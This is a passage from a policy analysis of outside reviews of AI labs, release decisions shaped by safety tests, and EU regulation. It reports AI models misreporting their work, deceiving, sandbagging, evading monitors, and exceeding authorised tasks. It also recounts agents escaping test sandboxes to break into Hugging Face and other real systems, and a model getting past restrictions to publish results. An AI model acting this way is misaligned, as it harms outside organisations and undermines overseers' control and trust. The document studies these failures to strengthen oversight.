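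Reviews also take time, during which the company builds new models. METR officially began its review of the February report on 6 March and finished on 27 April. By then Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. The next review was slower, with METR publishing its opinion of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report covered. Anthropic had trained Models 3 and 4 by then. A reviewer who finds a problem that late can correct the record and influence the next decision, but can't change the decision under review.

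No single organisation has all the expertise needed for these reviews. METR specialises in autonomous AI and said it lacked the knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity needed to judge whether AI research would be automated before work in those fields. It also depended on Anthropic's specialists for data and analysis. METR believes the two employees it worked with most closely knew more about measuring research acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but it also meant that METR learned about the data partly from the people whose conclusions it was checking.

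### Who pays, and who can edit the findings

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, as KSL notes. It does accept access to models and free tokens, which let it use the models without charge. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided these. It uses the access and tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing them would hurt METR, though less than losing a client hurts an auditor that depends on fees.

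Publication rights may matter more than money, since a company that can veto reviews can ensure only favourable ones appear. Anthropic's terms have changed considerably.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of automated research in the February report | The survey questions, extra documents and answers to queries | Sensitive information; it could also veto the whole review |
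| Review of misalignment in the August report | The internal version of the report | Any part; it could also veto the whole review |
| Assessment of research acceleration, published in November | Scores of unreleased models, research and computing data, interviews | Any non-public information |
| Embedded evaluators, announced in October | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture |

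Anthropic did not veto or redact either of the first two reviews. Readers of a published review can see this, but the public might never learn of a review that was vetoed. Anthropic reduced this risk during the spring review by letting METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. METR regarded the veto as a feature of a pilot project and wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

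The October terms go further. CNA reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They are allowed to publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. Evaluators with ongoing access could follow a model through training instead of receiving a file about it months later, so the arrangement would address the delay as well as the veto.

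The acceleration assessment appeared three weeks after that announcement, but under separate and less generous terms. McCandlish said this was because the work had begun well before the embedding arrangement. How much more METR could have published under the October terms depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "certain model architecture details". A narrow interpretation would let METR publish most evidence about the speed of research, but a broad one could cover almost any technique that makes training more efficient.

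### Dependence on developers' goodwill

Before Anthropic's October announcement, researchers and evaluators had worried that leading companies could influence reviews by controlling access and publication. Even without a bribe or threat, a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to describe a serious flaw as a "significant issue" without elaborating.

METR's record is some evidence against this. It told readers that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic responded by giving it more access. In November it published an unflattering correction to the August report while the company was preparing what could be the largest stock market listing in history. METR also does not seem to have sought a dramatic result. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

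In all three completed reviews in the table, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low, but disagreed about the evidence or the threshold. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an invited reviewer tells a developer that its risk is unacceptable and that it should stop.

Relying on invitations also means the public learns most about the companies most willing to be examined. The November assessment of acceleration covered only Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it dealt with a different risk, that of AI agents operating out of control inside those companies. Other developers might be speeding up as much as Anthropic, and a company that saw the headlines about Anthropic could reasonably conclude it was safer to keep its own figures private.

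Legal duties would remove that advantage. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the European Commission can already demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have. September's accord with President Trump includes external safety audits, and developers have until 31 December to hire auditors. These measures make outside review harder to avoid, but auditors hired by developers will have the same conflict of interest as the notified bodies that certify European products. They may also have less freedom to publish than METR.

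One advantage of voluntary access over compelled access is the help that company staff give reviewers. Anthropic's staff met METR's team often, collected data for it and explained what the data meant. An inspector with a court order might get the same files but far less help understanding them. The best arrangement would probably be a legal minimum of access that no company can withdraw, with companies free to offer more.

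### Findings that the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on research acceleration. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let it state its main conclusions about risk, reveal that redactions had occurred, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

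Earlier redactions had mattered much less. The public version of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, answering for METR on LessWrong, said none of the redactions affected the conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. In those projects, METR studied what models could do or how companies controlled them. The speed of research depends on how a company builds its models, which is what it most wants to keep from competitors.

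McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because the information is commercially sensitive and because publishing it could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about. The second reason is serious, because if a certain way of using AI agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, describing it in public could speed up less careful developers too.

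The two reasons for redaction nearly always apply to the same information. Anything that would help a rival catch up is a commercial secret and, on this argument, also a danger, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic redacted a passage for safety or for profit. The redactions also distort the public debate. Ord had to focus his criticism on the benchmark scores because they were the only detailed evidence he could see. Naam, who thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, made little use of Anthropic's data because the company had released less of it, and in less detail, than OpenAI.

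METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone, since METR has no shares to sell and saw most of the data. But METR's staff did not all agree on how to interpret the evidence, and a second team with the same files might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5.

Such a team could read the files without publishing them. thezvi wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. CAISI or the EU's AI Office would be better placed to judge the technical evidence, and either could say publicly whether it agreed with METR without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted passages after a fixed period, since a technique that would help competitors today may be common knowledge in a year. METR's critics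 could then check whether the hidden evidence was as strong as METR said.

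## What test results have changed in release decisions, and what they miss

Developers seldom publish the discussions behind a release, so it is hard to know whether a test result changed a decision or only supported one the company would have made anyway. The evidence is most convincing when a company gave up a plan to its own real disadvantage and named the result that led it to do so.

### Releases that tests stopped, delayed or restricted

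OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved it on 28 September. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

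The tests were probably decisive, because OpenAI gave up a flagship product the day before its own developer conference and named specific faults. But outsiders can't see how far the model fell short. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name. OpenAI was also under pressure. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier because agents had exceeded their instructions.

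In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, to selected and vetted partners under Project Glasswing. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a model that could find new flaws in operating systems, write attacks that used them and break into computer networks. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic said it wanted to reduce misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and give defenders time to adapt. It adds that companies had usually restricted their best models for commercial reasons. Commercial reasons may have played some part here too, but vetting the partners fits the security explanation better.

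No capability threshold required this restriction, because Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months earlier. A test result can therefore change a release even when no formal rule requires it, but outsiders then have no written standard to check the decision against.

There is weaker evidence that Apollo Research's advice changed the release of Claude Opus 4. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and released a later version that May with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic traced much of the problem to a fault in the early version's training, which it said it had fixed. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic would probably have fixed the fault anyway.

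Unfinished tests can also delay a release. On 12 July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, due the following week, to allow more safety tests. It was the second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Altman reported no bad result, but explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI released the model that August.

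### Releases that went ahead anyway

Other models went on sale with test results that look at least as bad. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it, according to its system card, as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 listed fabrication and "dishonesty when caught" among its greatest shortcomings compared with human staff.

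GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra both did worse than their predecessors on honesty, but OpenAI held back only GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests may have differed, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse overall. But between the two decisions, after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI had also begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Without the breach, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra despite its scores.

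GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September despite another poor test result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it controlled its written reasoning better and left out more incriminating material. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

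OpenAI's justification was that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model that hides its intentions better would also receive fewer flags, so this comparison can't fully resolve the concern. OpenAI's other tests did find Astra better at staying within its authorised limits.

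The company also released Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. The strongest hacking functions remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. The cyber tests therefore changed who could use which abilities but didn't stop the release.

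Developers can also release a flawed model because they have no test for the flaw. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, behaved slightly oddly. The formal tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that none of its release tests had measured flattery.

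### Harm during the tests

A check at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents taking a hacking test found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to look for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never intended to release, so no release check would have covered it.

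The test's design contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring also checked their method, and many continued their attacks without improving their score.

OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. In a later evaluation, it found that the normal ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Testers often have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the most informative tests can also be the most dangerous. But OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning without interfering with the measurement. It already monitored reasoning in many training runs and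 most internal programming work, but not in this test.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model broke into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. The environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although the models were told in their instructions that it didn't.

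Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often common faults occur, but it is likely to miss a rare, serious one.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, also identified two alignment problems, a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that a system was real, while a newer research model stopped. Closing the internet connection would fix the operational fault but not the alignment problems.

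Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given its models internet access too. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

Making tests more realistic could add to this danger, because a more convincing simulation makes it harder for a model to notice when it has left the simulation. Developers want realistic tests so that models don't recognise them and behave unusually well, but Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of a test. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell models that they *should not* use the internet, rather than that they have no access. That instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be connected to the internet.

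### Internal use of unreleased models

Some models do their most consequential work inside the company that built them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) assessed whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

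The behaviour probably arose because training rewards models for appearing to finish their tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that a model running out of computing power might take extra so that it could finish. On one hard programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR gave little weight to artificial tests of misbehaviour and relied more on records of what agents had actually done, including incidents that companies reported to it privately.

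Testing a model alone can't measure its opportunities to misbehave, because those depend on the company using it. Agents often have all the permissions of the employee who started them, and at Anthropic some cloud jobs could run outside the monitoring system. The models' main weakness was strategy. METR's embedded researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models could hardly tell which ones were effective.

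The Hugging Face breach, two months later, was consistent with METR's conclusion. OpenAI's agents ran unauthorised activity on its systems for weeks, and they rebuilt their message board almost as soon as staff had unknowingly erased it. But once a security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, it connected the activity to Hugging Face within a day. The agents had broken in by then, so the ability to shut down a rogue deployment offers limited protection if nobody is looking for one.

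OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. On one task, staff told the model to post its results only internally, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions so that it could publish them on a public site. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already copied the method.

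OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. Because it had designed the safeguards in response to such cases, the replay is only weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of failure.

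California's and the EU's rules both cover some internal use of AI models, so 80,000 Hours goes too far when it argues that laws in California, New York and the EU cover models only once companies begin to sell them. But neither California nor the EU requires an outsider to examine an internal model and the company's monitoring together, as METR did.

### Changes after release

A released model can become more dangerous without any change to the model itself. After the developer finishes testing, customers can connect it to better software, like the scaffold that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at hacking. Developers also add tools, and a model that was safe as a chatbot may need new tests before the developer lets it control a browser or send email.

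Customers can also train some models further. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler objected that it no longer required tests of these fine-tuned versions, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. OpenAI still plans to test further training if it intends to publish a model's weights, which is when such tests are most needed. But a customer who fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's own service could also weaken its refusals or teach it a specialised skill.

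OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but a developer can't recall or monitor weights that others have downloaded or stolen. No test run before publication can account for every tool that someone might later attach to the model, so developers have good reason to demand a larger safety margin before publishing weights.

### Whether European law covers testing

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and the model mainly responsible was never for sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act applies to the breach.

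The argument for applying it rests on Article 55, which requires assessing and reducing systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. That wording would have little effect if everything before sale were exempt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

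The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but that probably doesn't settle the dispute, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of an AI system's intended purpose and nobody planned these attacks. A stronger argument against applying the exemption is that it covers work before a model's release, and some of the models were already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale on 9 July, and in the following days agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private test data.

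There are good reasons to exempt research from the rules for finished products. Universities and small companies could hardly experiment if every trial had to meet them, and a developer that fears a fine might test less or disclose less. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. But regulators can protect experiments without ignoring damage to outsiders. The Commission's better argument is that Article 55 required the companies to assess the risk of such damage before they ran the tests.

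The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. The Commission received the replies on 24 November.

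Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission's planned formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The companies could also object that the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three incidents took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The duties themselves had applied for a year by that date.

### Checks before and after the release date

Researchers, developers and regulators have proposed or begun several further checks. Each would have helped with some of these failures and missed others.

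| Check | OpenAI's Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's three incidents | OpenAI's long-running model | A copied model with new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before testing or internal use | Perhaps, from warning signs in training | Yes, by confirming that the test environment was sealed | No, unless it included much longer tests | Only if testers anticipated the tools |
| Periodic risk report | Perhaps, by noticing that nobody monitored the tests | Perhaps, for the same reason | Perhaps | No |
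| Live monitoring | Probably, before the break-in | Probably | Yes | No |
| Incident reporting | Perhaps, if staff had passed on early signs | Yes, after the fact | Not the first failure | It could warn possible victims |

**Checks before internal use.** OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Hugging Face breach happened during research, so a review would have to start earlier to prevent a similar event. An earlier review could have found warning signs, since OpenAI's later analysis showed that attempts to probe its infrastructure and to communicate without permission had risen over a training run that contributed to the model. Anthropic acted on a similar sign in February 2026, when it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards.

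Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it during training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

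**Periodic risk reports.** Anthropic tried out this format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at very low but not fully negligible, and was published with an internal review and one by METR. Soon afterwards, METR began planning similar assessments of whole companies. Reports of this kind can reveal weaknesses that aren't specific to one model, such as agents with excessive permissions. In one case, METR's researcher found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

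But a report covers only the dangers its writers think of. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) appeared in April, the month of the earliest break-in. It focused mainly on a model misusing its access within an organisation, but the break-ins came from test environments run with a contractor. Anthropic later wrote of its wider security work that "what this work missed was evaluations". Reports issued every few months also come too late to stop an intrusion that takes days.

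**Monitoring.** OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Even a system half as quick would have given staff time to act, though. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

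The company has also extended monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. This monitoring could catch faults that appear only when customers connect the model to new software. But it depends on models' intentions remaining visible, and Astra's are less reliably visible than its predecessor's.

OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three of its own incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. State reporting deadlines would not have shortened the delay, because Anthropic didn't know it had anything to report. It found the incidents because a competitor had described what to look for, which is a strong reason to share reports with other developers as well as regulators.

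Test findings also have to reach leaders who can act on them. An internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand its significance. If the team's observations had reached them, OpenAI could have stopped the tests before the agents got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic might have started its own search almost two months earlier.
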